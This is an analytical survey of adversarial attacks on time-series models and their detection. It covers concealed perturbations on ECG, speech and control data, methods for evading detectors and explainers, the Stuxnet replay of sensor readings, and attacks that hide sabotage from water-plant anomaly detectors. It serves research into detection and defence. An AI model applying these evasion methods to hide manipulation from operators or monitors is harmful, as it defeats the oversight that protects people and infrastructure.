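The 2020 detector had been tested against attacks on only one trained network. In *Towards undetectable adversarial attack on time series classification* (2025), Kim, Lee and colleagues repeated the test with fully connected, convolutional and recurrent networks. They kept the L∞ budget at 0.1 and computed sample entropy and DFA with windows of 3, 5, 7 and 9 points. They trained their support vector machines on both attacked and clean series, which makes detection easier.

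The detectors' mean accuracy was between 0.85 and 0.88 against FGSM, depending on the network under attack, and between 0.78 and 0.87 against BIM. Guessing would score 0.5. These averages cover 55 UCR datasets, apparently those on which detection beat chance, so they may be too high for the archive as a whole. They still cast doubt on a result from Pialla and colleagues, whose small convolutional detector reached only 62% against BIM. That detector may have been weak, in which case its low detection rate is not evidence that the attack was concealed.

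The averages hide large differences between datasets. The table shows the detectors' accuracy against FGSM on six of them.

| Dataset | Fully connected network | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| OliveOil | 0.98 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| FordA | 0.85 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| LargeKitchenAppliances | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Computers | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| ECG200 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
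| Rock | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

The detectors were almost perfect on OliveOil but little better than guessing on Rock. The signals that will hide an attack are not obvious in advance. On FordA, the detectors recognised nearly all the attacks on two of the three networks, even though the dataset consists of engine noise, which might seem likely to hide a jagged perturbation.

The differences within a row are even stronger evidence. FGSM moves every point by the full budget, so the three perturbations on any one dataset have the same L∞, L2 and L0 norms, unless some networks give more gradients of exactly zero than others. They differ only in which points go up and which go down. On Computers, detection accuracy was 0.92 for the perturbation that fools the fully connected network and 0.55 for the one that fools the convolutional network, yet a budget in any of the three norms would allow both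 or neither.

### Lost trends and needless changes

Kim and colleagues looked for what made an attack detectable in a 128-point series that BIM had altered to fool a convolutional network. Between steps 10 and 20, where the values range from 0 to 1, the attacked series roughly follows the original. Between steps 80 and 120, where the original is flat, the attacked series swings between −0.1 and 0.1, and the difference is easy to see. They then calculated the ratio of the attacked series' spread to the original's in windows of five points. It stayed below 5 in the first stretch and exceeded 5 almost everywhere in the flat one. They call this a ratio of standard deviations, but their formula has no square roots and so compares variances. A ratio of 5 therefore means that the local standard deviation has slightly more than doubled.

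The attack destroyed the local trend, as in the flat stretch example. The series' sample entropy rose from 0.08 to 0.30, and the gap between the two series was widest for short windows.

BIM also changes many points unnecessarily. Kim and colleagues used differential evolution, a trial-and-error search method, to undo as many of these changes as possible while keeping the wrong label. This removed 49% of the changes but took 24.62 seconds for this one series. The entropy only fell to 0.29, so the detector still flagged the result. They then tried SparseFool, an attack from image research that changes as few points as it can, with no limit on the size of each change. It fooled the network by changing just four points. The entropy returned to 0.08, but the four spikes raised the DFA measure from 0.08 to 0.12, and the detector flagged this series too.

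On five datasets, the average detection rate was 0.92 for BIM, 0.84 for BIM with the unnecessary changes removed, and 0.89 for SparseFool. So altering fewer points is not enough to hide an attack from this detector if the remaining changes are large or fall in the wrong places.

### The trend-adaptive interval attack

Kim and colleagues designed an attack to avoid both problems. It gives each point its own limit, in proportion to the local standard deviation σₜ:

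εₜ = ε · σₜ / σ_max

If the active stretch in the opening example is the most active part of the series, its limit remains 0.1 and the limit in the flat stretch is 0.004. Random changes of ±0.004 would raise the standard deviation of the flat stretch by 2%, from 0.02 to 0.0204, the same percentage increase as in the active stretch.

These limits are not strict. The attack maximises

L(f(x + δ), y) − c · Σ | |δₜ| − εₜ |, subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

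where L is the classification loss and the weight c is 0, 1, 10 or 100, whichever works best for the model. The penalty applies only once the model has given a wrong answer, so the attack first finds a perturbation that works and then makes it less conspicuous. (Kim and colleagues describe the penalty as applying to changes above the limit, but the formula also penalises changes below it.)

The attack also alters only some stretches of the series. It adds up the gradient over each window of five points and changes the points in windows where the sum exceeds a threshold. If the model still gives the right answer after half of the 20 steps, the threshold starts to fall, so the attack can change more of the series. Positive and negative gradients cancel in the sum, so the attack tends to select windows where the gradients push neighbouring points in the same direction. This probably makes the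 perturbation less jagged, an effect that smooth attacks achieve with an explicit penalty.

On the 128-point series, the attack fooled the network by changing five neighbouring points. Both measures of irregularity stayed at 0.08, the detector did not flag the series, and the attack took about as long as BIM.

The next table gives averages over all the datasets. The first three numeric columns show detection accuracy. The last three show how often an attack succeeded, meaning it fooled the classifier and the detector missed it.

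| Network | FGSM detected | BIM detected | Trend-adaptive detected | FGSM success | BIM success | Trend-adaptive success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 6.07% | 7.16% | 41.15% |
| Convolutional | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.64 | 6.17% | 16.19% | 52.86% |
| Recurrent | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.61 | 6.36% | 15.32% | 44.41% |

All three attacks stayed within the same L∞ bound of 0.1. The detector's accuracy on the trend-adaptive attack was 0.61 to 0.64, which is better than guessing, but with the detector in place this attack still succeeded about three to six times as often as BIM. The detector had been trained on examples of all three attacks, so the trend-adaptive attack did not succeed merely because it was unfamiliar.

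Results varied far more on individual datasets. On Wine, the trend-adaptive attack succeeded every time against all three networks, while FGSM and BIM never succeeded. On ECG5000, a dataset of heartbeats, the trend-adaptive attack succeeded against the recurrent network only 5.7% of the time, compared with 11.0% for BIM. On one dataset of insect feeding signals, no attack succeeded against the recurrent network.

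The objection that Kim and colleagues used the wrong norm is partly right. Five points that each move by at most 0.1 give an L2 norm of at most 0.22, but BIM can reach 1.13 by moving all 128. The trend-adaptive attack is therefore hard to detect partly because its perturbation is smaller in L2. When Kim and colleagues added each part of the attack to BIM separately, the rule for choosing stretches lowered the detection rate to between 0.63 and 0.65. Adding the limits for each point lowered it only slightly further. Most of the drop in detection came from leaving most of the series unchanged, which an L2 or L0 budget would partly reflect. But no norm budget can explain why some of the three FGSM patterns on Computers were so much easier to detect than others.

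### Heartbeat traces judged by clinicians

A detector computes quantities that a human reader would not, so it may catch a perturbation that a person misses. Han, Hu and colleagues tested this with doctors in *Adversarial Examples for Electrocardiograms* (2019, later published in *Nature Medicine*). They attacked a convolutional network that sorts electrocardiograms into normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation, other rhythms and noise. The network was trained on 90% of a public collection of 8,528 recordings, each 9 seconds to about a minute long.

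PGD gave the traces small square steps that a heart could not produce. Han and colleagues therefore replaced each point of the perturbation with a weighted average of its neighbours, using bell-shaped weights of five different widths, and optimised the perturbation with this smoothing applied. Their attack changed the diagnosis of 74% of the test recordings that the network had classified correctly.

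Two clinicians, one a specialist in the heart's electrical activity, then judged the results. They first looked at 250 pairs, each an original trace and a smoothly altered version that had fooled the network, and said whether both traces belonged to the same class. On average, they said yes for 246.5 pairs.

The clinicians also had to pick out the altered trace in each pair. They were right for 95% of 100 pairs altered by PGD, but for only 62% of 100 pairs altered by the smooth attack. On the smooth pairs, the specialist scored 65% and the other clinician 59%. Han and colleagues slightly overstate the result when they call their altered traces indistinguishable from the originals. If the clinicians recognised some altered traces and guessed the rest, they recognised about 24% of those made by the smooth attack and 90% of those made by PGD.

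Smoothing keeps a perturbation within its L∞ limit, because an average of numbers between −10 and 10 also lies between −10 and 10. Han and colleagues set the limit at 10 for both the smooth attack and the PGD run that it starts from. The paper implies but does not state that the PGD traces shown to the clinicians had the same limit. If they did, the difference between 95% and 62% arose under a single L∞ limit. The smooth perturbations were probably smaller in L2, though, because averaging cancels neighbouring changes with opposite signs.

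Chen, Huang and colleagues (2019) made a more direct comparison on the same collection of recordings in *ECGadv*. One of their attacks minimises the L2 norm of the perturbation. Another ignores the norm and minimises the variance of the jumps between neighbouring points of the perturbation, which is zero if the whole trace moves up by a constant. They showed 57 people without medical training sets of traces, each with an original and two altered versions, and asked which version was closer to the original. Five people judged each set.

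In 81% of cases, the majority chose the version with the smoother perturbation over one from an attack designed to keep the L2 norm small. The purely smooth version was also preferred in 60% of cases to one from a third attack, which optimised for both smoothness and a small L2 norm. The L2 penalty therefore seems to have made the altered traces look less like the originals. Participants had to choose one of the two versions, so the study does not show that they would have overlooked the smoother changes.

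Chen and colleagues also showed three cardiologists 48 traces in random order, made up of 12 originals and three altered versions of each. The cardiologists gave every altered trace the same diagnosis as its original, including those from the L2 attack. They noticed some of the changes but attributed them to instrument noise. Most of the changes were in the valleys between beats, and the cardiologists based their diagnoses on the intervals between peaks.

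An attacker may therefore escape suspicion with a change that people can see. A small change can also draw attention. For example, a doctor who mistakes a small spike for an extra heartbeat might order a new recording. The usual phrase "imperceptible attack" does not distinguish changes that nobody sees from changes that people see but excuse.

How people see a change also depends on how it is displayed. Chen and colleagues plotted two lists of numbers between −1 and 1, which differed by 0.1 at a few positions, as curves and as rows of grey squares. The differences stand out much more in the curves. Chen and colleagues also cite two studies in which people's rankings of curves by similarity agreed better with dynamic time warping (DTW) than with Euclidean distance. This supports using distances designed for time series, although Chen and colleagues found that an attack based on a differentiable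 version of DTW still left suspicious spikes.

### Altered speech played to listeners

A sound recording is a time series, and researchers have run more perception tests on sound than on other signals. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) tested perturbations of one-second spoken commands such as "yes" and "stop". Each perturbation was universal, meant to fool the model on every recording of a given command, and had an L2 norm of at most 0.1.

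Earlier studies had compared the loudest point of the perturbation with that of the speech and accepted a difference of 32 decibels, which makes the perturbation's peak about one fortieth as high. The new perturbations were very quiet by this standard, with an average difference of more than 40 decibels, or a peak ratio of less than one hundredth, for every spoken command.

Eighteen people then took a listening test. In each trial they heard a clean clip and an altered one, then a repeat of one of the two, and had to say which one was repeated. Six people heard quiet clips, six heard medium-loud clips and six heard loud clips. Each person did six trials, giving 36 trials per loudness level.

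| Loudness of the original clip | Correct answers | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 97.2% | 85–99% |
| Medium | 91.7% | 78–98% |
| High | 55.6% | 38–72% |

The same L2 norm limit applied at all three levels. Listeners almost always heard the difference in quiet clips, but in loud clips their accuracy was within the margin of error of the 50% expected from guessing, a wide margin with 36 trials. The quiet and loud clips correspond to the flat and active stretches in the opening example.

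Peak loudness misses the problem because it measures only the loudest instant. Vadillo and Santana split each recording into a voice part, containing 95% of the energy, and the surrounding background. Most of the perturbations exceeded the accepted threshold when measured by average loudness in the background. In about half the cases, the perturbation was at least a tenth as strong as the background.

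The listeners also rated how natural each clip sounded. Of the altered quiet clips, 86.9% received one of the two lowest scores on a five-point scale, compared with 14.7% of the clean ones. Yet listeners misidentified the command in only 13 of 216 clips, nine of which were clean. Testing only whether people could recognise the command would have missed the artificial noise.

Universal perturbations have to be larger than perturbations for a single recording. Vadillo and Santana judged their single-recording perturbations "undoubtedly imperceptible" and did not test them on listeners. Their experiment therefore shows that the accepted threshold does not guarantee that a perturbation is inaudible. It does not show how many single-recording attacks people can hear. SoS-VO's *Seeking a Way of Preventing Audio Models for AI Machine Learning*, a summary on a security research site, reports that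 the published version of the study had 36 participants. In an account from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo says that different types of audio will probably need different metrics.

A model of human hearing can make an attack less noticeable without making it imperceptible. Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, kept perturbations near a masking threshold, the level below which the original sound should make them inaudible. Despite the paper's title, people could often hear the perturbations in attacks designed to survive playback in a room. Evaluators reported noise in 83% of these clips, compared with 100% of similar clips made without the threshold and 6% of clean clips. When comparing two clips, they identified the original 89% of the time.

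Researchers running online listening tests can't control participants' headphones or the noise in their rooms. *On the Exploitability of Audio Machine Learning Pipelines to Surreptitious Adversarial Examples* (2021) argues that a claim of imperceptibility requires testing in a soundproof chamber with controlled headphones. Its own online study tested only whether altered clips sounded plausible. Poor equipment may explain why participants in an online test hear no change, but it makes the result more convincing when they do hear one, as Qin and colleagues' evaluators did.

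### Sequences of movement

*Illusory Attacks* (2022) examines attacks on systems that act on a stream of observations, such as a controller that balances a pole on a moving cart. An attack can make each observation look normal while the sequence shows the pole moving in a physically impossible way. The paper's illusory attack tries to keep the whole sequence statistically consistent. Ten people watched sequences from several attacks, all with a budget of 0.2, and noticed two of the other attack types but not the illusory one. The sample is small, but the result agrees with the heartbeat evidence, where the pattern of a perturbation also mattered at a fixed limit.

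*Bones of Contention* (2025) reports a larger study of attacks on models that recognise actions from the positions of a person's joints. The attacks had a fixed limit and concentrated on the joints that most influenced the model. The researchers did not think the limit alone could show whether the motions still looked natural, so they recruited 80 people online to judge 10 clean and 60 altered motions for consistency, naturalness and realness. The participants gave similar ratings to clean and altered motions. This is some evidence that people don't notice the changes, but it is weaker evidence than the clinicians' test, in which the original trace was available for comparison.

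### Attacks that people have not judged

Many time-series attacks described as imperceptible or hard to detect have never been tested this way. Kim and colleagues report no human participants, so it is unclear whether the trend-adaptive attack escapes people as well as detectors. A burst of five altered points might be easy to see in an otherwise smooth curve. Pialla, Gu, Tamura and their colleagues did not have independent readers judge their attacks either, and Sokerin, Ding and their colleagues measured concealment with detectors.

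Wang and colleagues are an exception, since they recruited 65 volunteers for TSFool. However, they asked the volunteers which class an altered series seemed to fit. Their answers show whether the series still resembles its original class, but reveal little about whether people can see the change. The three cardiologists, for example, all gave every altered trace its original label, although they could see that something had disturbed some of the traces.

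To test the norm directly, researchers would need to show people perturbations with equal L∞ and L2 norms, placed in flat or active parts of the same series and in smooth or jagged patterns. None of these studies controls all of those factors at once. Still, detection ranges from near-certainty to chance both in the FGSM results, where every norm is fixed, and in the speech results, where the L2 limit is fixed. At the budgets researchers commonly use, whether a change is visible depends on its position in the series and its pattern as well as its norm.

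## What "undetectable" means when the detector can change

An operator who discovers a new attack can generate more examples of it and retrain the detector. "Undetectable" can therefore mean that one particular detector misses the attack, that a detector retrained on the attack still misses it, or that no possible detector could find it.

Suppose an attack always raises the seventh reading of a series by 0.3. A detector that measures how jagged the series is may miss this, but a retrained detector would soon learn to check the seventh reading. If the attacker instead replaces the whole series with a genuine recording picked at random from the same source, no detector given only the series can do better than chance.

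### What the Concealability score measures

The Concealability score of Sokerin and colleagues is 1 minus the discriminator's F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of alarms that are right) and recall (the share of attacks that raise an alarm). The same attack can score anywhere from 0.33 to 1 against detectors that are all useless. On a test set with equal numbers of clean and attacked series, a coin flip has a precision and recall of 0.5, so the attack scores 0.5. A detector that always raises the alarm has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, so the attack scores 0.33. A detector that never raises the alarm has an F1 of 0, so the attack scores 1.

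Concealability can be high even when the detector has found a real trace of the attack. For example, a detector that catches 6.5% of attacks and never raises a false alarm has an F1 of 0.122, which gives a Concealability of 0.878. The sum version of the concealed attack achieved that same score on average.

The score also depends on the alarm threshold. In the examples that Sokerin and colleagues plot, the discriminator's estimated probability of attack was close to 1 for plain attacks and below 0.2 for concealed ones. A threshold of 0.5 misses the concealed attacks. But if the discriminator typically gave clean series 0.01 and concealed attacks 0.1, a threshold of 0.05 would catch the attacks. Plotting the detection rate against the false-alarm rate at every threshold would show whether the discriminator can catch concealed attacks without flagging many clean series.

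On the Coffee dataset, the plain iFGSM attack on the convolutional network received a Successfulness of 1.0, which is possible only if its Concealability was also 1.0. Because plain iFGSM is not designed to avoid detection, its perfect Concealability must come from a failure of the discriminator.

### Retraining the discriminator

The same discriminator guided and scored the concealed attacks. It was trained on plain attacks, not concealed ones, and its weights stayed frozen. Sokerin and colleagues contrast this with a generative adversarial network, in which the discriminator keeps learning as the generator improves. They report no test with a discriminator retrained on the concealed attacks. The large rise in average Concealability is therefore good evidence that the attack can exploit one known model, but little evidence of how well a retrained model would detect it.

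Pialla, Kim and their colleagues did train their detectors on the attacks they tested, and the detectors still averaged below 65% accuracy against the smooth and trend-adaptive attacks. This is better evidence of concealment, but each team tried only one type of detector, and a more capable one might do better.

A more demanding test would generate concealed attacks on the training series and use them to retrain several discriminators with different architectures. The attacker would then adapt to the retrained models, and the cycle would repeat. A separate discriminator, which the attacker had never used, would score the final attacks. If its accuracy were still near 50% after several rounds, there would be much stronger evidence that the attack is concealed.

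### Ten detectors bypassed in 2017

Image researchers have already studied part of this problem. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detectors from seven papers on handwritten digits and small colour photographs. They considered an attacker who doesn't know that a detector exists, one who knows everything about it, and one who knows its training method but lacks its parameters and exact training data.

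Several detectors failed even against the unaware attacker. One examined the classifier's inner layers and recognised FGSM and another simple attack with 99% probability. But against Carlini and Wagner's stronger attack, the best version they could train caught 81% of attacks and falsely flagged 28% of clean images.

Retraining helped with another detector, a separate network that learns to tell clean digits from attacked ones. After training on the strong attack, it recognised 98% of new examples. Carlini and Wagner then attacked the classifier and detector together by treating "attacked" as one more label. If the classifier's highest score for any ordinary label is 3 and the detector's output is z, the extra label scores 3(z + 1). When z = 0.5, the extra label scores 4.5 and the combined model outputs "attacked". When z = −0.5, it scores 1.5 and the model outputs the ordinary label instead.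 The attacker only has to run an ordinary attack on the combined model, aiming for a wrong label other than "attacked". This worked every time, and the average L2 norm of the perturbation rose only from 2.05 to 2.31.

The obvious combined attack does not always work. One detector, which switches off random parts of the classifier and checks whether its answers stay consistent, still caught 60% of attacks designed this way. Carlini and Wagner then changed the loss function so that the attack had to fool many randomly altered copies of the classifier at once, and 98% of attacks succeeded. The first attack alone would have made the detector seem far safer than it was.

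They bypassed all ten detectors. They also found that an attacker doesn't need access to the detector. In one experiment, they split the training data in half, trained a detector on each half and attacked only one. With somewhat larger perturbations, 98% of the attacks also fooled the other. Concealed attacks on time series might transfer in the same way, which would partly answer the objection that the same discriminator both guided and scored the attacks. Such transfer would not show that they could fool a discriminator retrained on concealed attacks.

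### Why detection is nearly as hard as robust classification

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) explains why a strong detector is hard to build. Suppose a model can refuse to answer when it suspects an attack. It labels a clean input x correctly, and for any input within a distance ε of x, it either gives the right label or refuses. Tramèr shows how to turn this model into a classifier that never refuses and resists every attack within ε/2 of x.

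If the model refuses an attacked input x′, the new classifier searches for any input within ε/2 of x′ that the model accepts, and returns the model's label for it. At least one exists, because x is within ε/2 of x′ and the model accepts it. Any input the search finds is within ε of x, because both are within ε/2 of x′, so its label must be correct.

The search would take far too long in practice. But it needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a shortage of data, not of computing time, limits robust classifiers. Claiming a strong detector therefore implies that a strong robust classifier is possible, and anyone can check whether that is plausible. One published detector of attacks on photographs was reported to have 75% robust accuracy at an L2 budget of 2.9. This implies a classifier with 75% robust accuracy at 1.45, where the best one known at the time reached 30%. Of 14 published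 detectors, 12 implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Tramèr attributes this mainly to designers testing their detectors only against fixed attacks.

The proof requires a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it covers both time series and images under the L2 and L∞ norms, but not under dynamic time warping (DTW). For norm budgets, it narrows the dispute because it shows that, ignoring computing time, resisting every attack within ε that also escapes a detector is about as hard as resisting every attack within ε/2.

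### The best possible detector

Tramèr's result concerns the worst case inside a ball. Statistics also sets a limit on how well any detector can do on average. Let P be the distribution of clean series and Q the distribution of attacked ones. The total variation distance TV(P, Q) is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Raising an alarm is one such event, so no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than TV(P, Q). When half the series are attacked, accuracy is the average of the detection rate and the share of clean series that raise no alarm. Hence

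best accuracy = (1 + TV(P, Q)) / 2

The best detector raises an alarm whenever the series is more probable under Q than under P.

Suppose clean readings are independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and an attacker adds 0.05 to every reading. If the defender knows all this, the best detector averages the readings and raises an alarm if the average is above 0.025. The average varies less as the record gets longer.

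| Readings | Standard deviation of the average | Total variation distance | Best accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.032 | 0.57 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The same change is almost impossible to detect from one reading but almost certain to be detected from 10,000, so a claim that an attack is undetectable is incomplete unless it gives the length of the record.

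For any known perturbation δ in this kind of noise, the best detector's accuracy is Φ(‖δ‖₂/2), so the L2 norm measures concealment exactly. If the noise varies along the series, each change must first be divided by the local standard deviation. Under the same budget, a single change of 0.1 can be detected with an accuracy of 0.99 in a flat stretch where the noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, but only 0.54 in an active stretch where it is 0.5.

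Real defenders know less than the one in this example. If calibration errors give each recording its own constant offset, with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best detection accuracy levels off at 0.69 however long the recording is. An attacker can also hide the pattern by randomly shifting each reading up or down by 0.05. The best detection accuracy after 10,000 readings is then about 0.54 instead of 0.99, although every norm of the perturbation is the same. But random changes rarely fool a classifier. An effective attack has to follow the classifier's gradients, and a defender who knows the classifier can look for that pattern.

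### Stealth in control theory

Control engineers already define stealth against every possible detector. Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, study an attacker who replaces the commands sent to a machine while its controller checks the sensor readings for signs of interference. They call an attack strictly stealthy if no detector's detection rate exceeds its false-alarm rate. This requires the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distributions of attacked and normal readings to be 0.

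A looser grade of stealth allows a fixed amount of KL divergence per reading. In the Gaussian example, the shift of 0.05 adds 0.05²/2 = 0.00125 per reading, or 12.5 over 10,000 readings. A detector that has to catch a fixed share of attacks can lower its false-alarm rate roughly in proportion to e^(−total divergence). For a total of 12.5, this factor is about four in a million.

Bai and colleagues also calculate how much damage a stealthy attacker can do. In the linear systems they study, a strictly stealthy attacker cannot make the controller's predictions any worse. With an allowance of 0.00125 per reading and a single sensor, the attacker can increase the expected squared prediction error by at most about 7% of the normal variance of the gap between predicted and measured values. The attack that reaches this limit makes the gaps look like slightly stronger independent noise. Any correlation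 between successive gaps would give the detector more evidence.

Khazraei and Pajic (2023), in *Vulnerability Analysis of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy False Data Injection Attacks*, object that an allowance per reading lets evidence accumulate until the attack can be detected from a long record. They instead require that no detector's detection rate ever exceed its false-alarm rate by more than a fixed amount. If that amount is 0.1, no detector's accuracy can ever exceed 0.55. The shift of 0.05 stays within this 0.1 limit for only 25 readings.

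Some very damaging attacks can meet this standard indefinitely. Consider a pole that a controller keeps balanced on a moving cart. Khazraei and Pajic prove that systems of this kind, which are unstable by themselves but stable under control, are vulnerable. An attacker who controls every sensor starts by misreporting the pole's position very slightly. The controller reacts to the false position, so the real pole begins to fall, while the false readings settle back towards normal. Each reading adds less evidence than the one before. If the amounts are 0.001, 0.0005, 0.00025 and so on, the total never exceeds 0.002, however long the attack lasts. A smaller initial false offset leaves less evidence, but the pole takes longer to fall.

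This does not contradict the result of Bai and colleagues, because the attack must begin with a nonzero change to the readings and is therefore not strictly stealthy. In the simplest version of the proof, the attacker must also know the system's equations, its true state and every command. The system must also contain some noise, because in a perfectly predictable system any change to the readings could in theory reveal the attack.

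### Rare attacks and false alarms

An accurate detector can still be useless if attacks are rare. Suppose one window in 10,000 is attacked, and the detector catches 90% of attacked windows and falsely flags 5% of clean ones. In 10,000 windows, it raises an average of 0.9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones, so about one alarm in 560 is right. If an operator needs five minutes to check each alarm, the false ones take almost 42 hours. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

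Benchmarks hide this problem because they contain far more positive cases. In a widely used dataset from a Mars rover, about 10% of the test data are anomalous. With the same detection and false-alarm rates, about two in three alarms on that dataset would be correct.

The Concealability score changes with the mix too. On a balanced test set, this detector's F1 score is 0.92, so the attack's Concealability is 0.08. With one attacked window in 10,000, the same detector's F1 score against the same attack is 0.004, so the Concealability is 0.996. Sokerin and colleagues trained their discriminators on equal numbers of clean and attacked series, but they do not give the mix for the final test, which makes their scores harder to interpret.

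Accuracy alone is also a poor guide. On a balanced set, a detector with 60% accuracy might catch 20% of attacks with no false alarms, or it might catch every attack and falsely flag 80% of clean series. The first could be very useful, while the second would raise too many false alarms for an operator to check. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend reporting at least the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one series in 10,000 is an attack, even a 1% rate produces about 100 false alarms for each real attack.

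### Attacks on anomaly detectors

An anomaly detector is usually a neural network itself, and an attacker can fool it directly. In *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models’ Adversarial Vulnerability*, Tariq, Le and Woo (2022) applied FGSM and PGD to several leading detectors, with an L∞ budget of 0.1 on standardised data. They assumed the attacker had compromised a sensor or the link that carries its data. The attacks reduced some detectors' performance to 0%.

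A small perturbation can hide an anomaly because it changes both the reading and the detector's prediction of it. Suppose a detector extends the straight line through the last two readings and raises an alarm if the next one is more than 0.4 away. After readings of 0, 0.5 and 1.0, it predicts 1.5, so a reading of 2.0 raises the alarm. An attacker who can move each reading by up to 0.1 changes 0.5, 1.0 and 2.0 to 0.4, 1.1 and 1.9. The detector now predicts 1.8 for the last reading, and the gap is only 0.1. The altered 1.1 doesn't raise an alarm either, because it is 0.3 from its predicted value of 0.8.

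Tariq and colleagues also attacked in the opposite direction, to make normal data look anomalous. One of their targets was a detector that the Korean Aerospace Research Institute uses to monitor a satellite. In their example, the detector correctly found the anomaly in the original series, but after the attack it flagged the entire input. This attack is not concealed, but it could be very effective, because an operator who receives hundreds of false alarms may switch the detector off or overlook a real alarm.

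### Attacks on explanations

Some operators check a classifier with an explainer, a model that highlights the parts of a series that most influenced the classifier's answer. If the highlighted region suddenly moves or spreads out, they suspect the answer. *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Explanation for Time Series Classifiers via Dual-Target Attacks* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that an attacker can change the classifier's answer while leaving the explanation almost intact.

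Plain gradient attacks tend to disturb explanations because they alter nearly every point, and many of the altered points then gain a little importance. The new attack, TSEF, avoids this in two steps. It first learns which connected stretches of the series most influence both the label and the explanation. It then strengthens or weakens particular frequencies within those stretches and scales the result to stay within an L∞ budget of 10% of the series' range.

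On a simulated dataset called LowVar, with an explainer called TimeX++, TSEF and PGD produced the chosen wrong label about equally often, in 84.8% and 84.6% of cases. But the explanation matched the correct region much more closely after TSEF (0.845, where 1 is perfect) than after PGD (0.258). The match was 0.786 after harmless random noise, so the explanation was at least as close to the correct region after TSEF as after the noise.

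The gain was much smaller on heartbeats, where the match was 0.713 for TSEF and 0.639 for PGD. On a dataset of epilepsy recordings, TSEF preserved the explanation well but produced the chosen label only 20% of the time. The attack needs gradients from both the classifier and the explainer. As with the frozen discriminator, the explainer that guided the attack also supplied the main scores, so a different type of explainer might still reveal the change.

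### What detectors cost the attacker

Defenders of detection reply that a detector can be worth having even if a determined attacker can beat it. Five of the ten image detectors made attacks no harder, and the others made them harder by very different amounts. Some required perturbations only about 10% larger. The detector based on random changes to the classifier required perturbations about five times as large on photographs, though these were still invisible. On digits, it raised the average norm from 2.05 to 3.68, close to the level at which people begin to notice the change.

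A detector also makes long attacks riskier. Suppose the operator responds only after five alarms in a row from the detector with a 90% detection rate and a 5% false alarm rate. If the detector's errors are independent, this rule still catches 59% of attacks lasting exactly five windows, and the chance of five consecutive false alarms is about one in 3.2 million. At 10,000 windows a day, that is roughly one false response a year. A real system would do worse, because overlapping windows and faulty sensors produce runs of false alarms. Even so, an attacker who needs hours of false readings has a much harder task than one who needs a single wrong label.

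## What real adversaries can change in a data stream

A household can tamper with its own electricity meter but not with its neighbours' meters, while an intruder in a factory's control network may be able to replace every reading that the operators see. A norm budget does not distinguish between these attackers. The feasible perturbations depend on which readings the attacker can alter, when, and who or what might detect the change. These constraints differ widely between industrial plants, power grids, phone networks and banks.

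### Replayed readings at Natanz

The best-known attack on industrial sensor data is Stuxnet, malware that targeted the centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) reconstructs its methods from the code and from intelligence about the plant. One version placed itself between the sensors and the controller's legitimate program. It recorded 21 seconds of normal readings and replayed them in a loop while it tried to raise the gas pressure in the centrifuges, so the operators' screens showed a steady process.

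The replayed readings were normal but could be far from the true ones. Suppose the pressure normally has a standard deviation of 1 unit and the attack raises it by 20 units. The false readings then differ from the true ones by about 20 standard deviations, or 200 times the common budget of 0.1 on z-normalised data. If the attacker raises the pressure further, the perturbation grows, but the screens look the same. A norm budget would therefore exclude the most damaging versions of this attack first.

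Gilmer and colleagues looked for a case in which attackers must keep their inputs indistinguishable from the originals. Stuxnet does not quite fit, because its false readings had to resemble normal operation, not the true state of the centrifuges.

The operators' idea of normal also depended on the plant. Iran's centrifuges broke down so often that the control screens routinely showed some of them as shut off, so operators had less reason to suspect sabotage. But real sensor noise does not repeat exactly, so a program that compared each reading with the one 21 seconds earlier could have exposed the loop.

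A later version of Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges. Langner describes it as much simpler than the earlier one and speculates that by then the attackers no longer cared much about detection. The need for concealment can apparently change even within one campaign. Nobody knows how many controllers the malware infected, so it is uncertain how much damage either version did.

### Hiding an attack on a water system

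*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba et al., 2019) tests whether replay also fools a neural-network detector, and what an attacker can do with only some of the sensors. The experiments use data from two water systems. BATADAL is a simulated network with 43 sensors read every 15 minutes. WADI is a real test plant in Singapore, with data taken from 82 sensors every second. In both, the attacker disturbs the water supply and then falsifies the readings to hide the disturbance from an autoencoder trained on normal operation.

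One study compared three ways of falsifying the readings. Replay replaces current readings with those from the same hour on an earlier day. A search attack repeatedly alters readings and checks the detector's response, which requires full knowledge of the detector. In a learned attack, the attacker trains an autoencoder on normal readings and uses it to make suspicious readings look normal, which requires no access to the detector.

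The table shows the detector's recall, here the share of attacked time steps that it flags. In the lower rows, the attacker can falsify readings only from the sensors connected to one industrial controller.

| Falsified readings | BATADAL | WADI |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| All sensors, replay | 0 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, search | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| All sensors, learned | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| One controller, replay | 0.36 | 0.64 |
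| One controller, search | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| One controller, learned | 0.34 | 0.36 |

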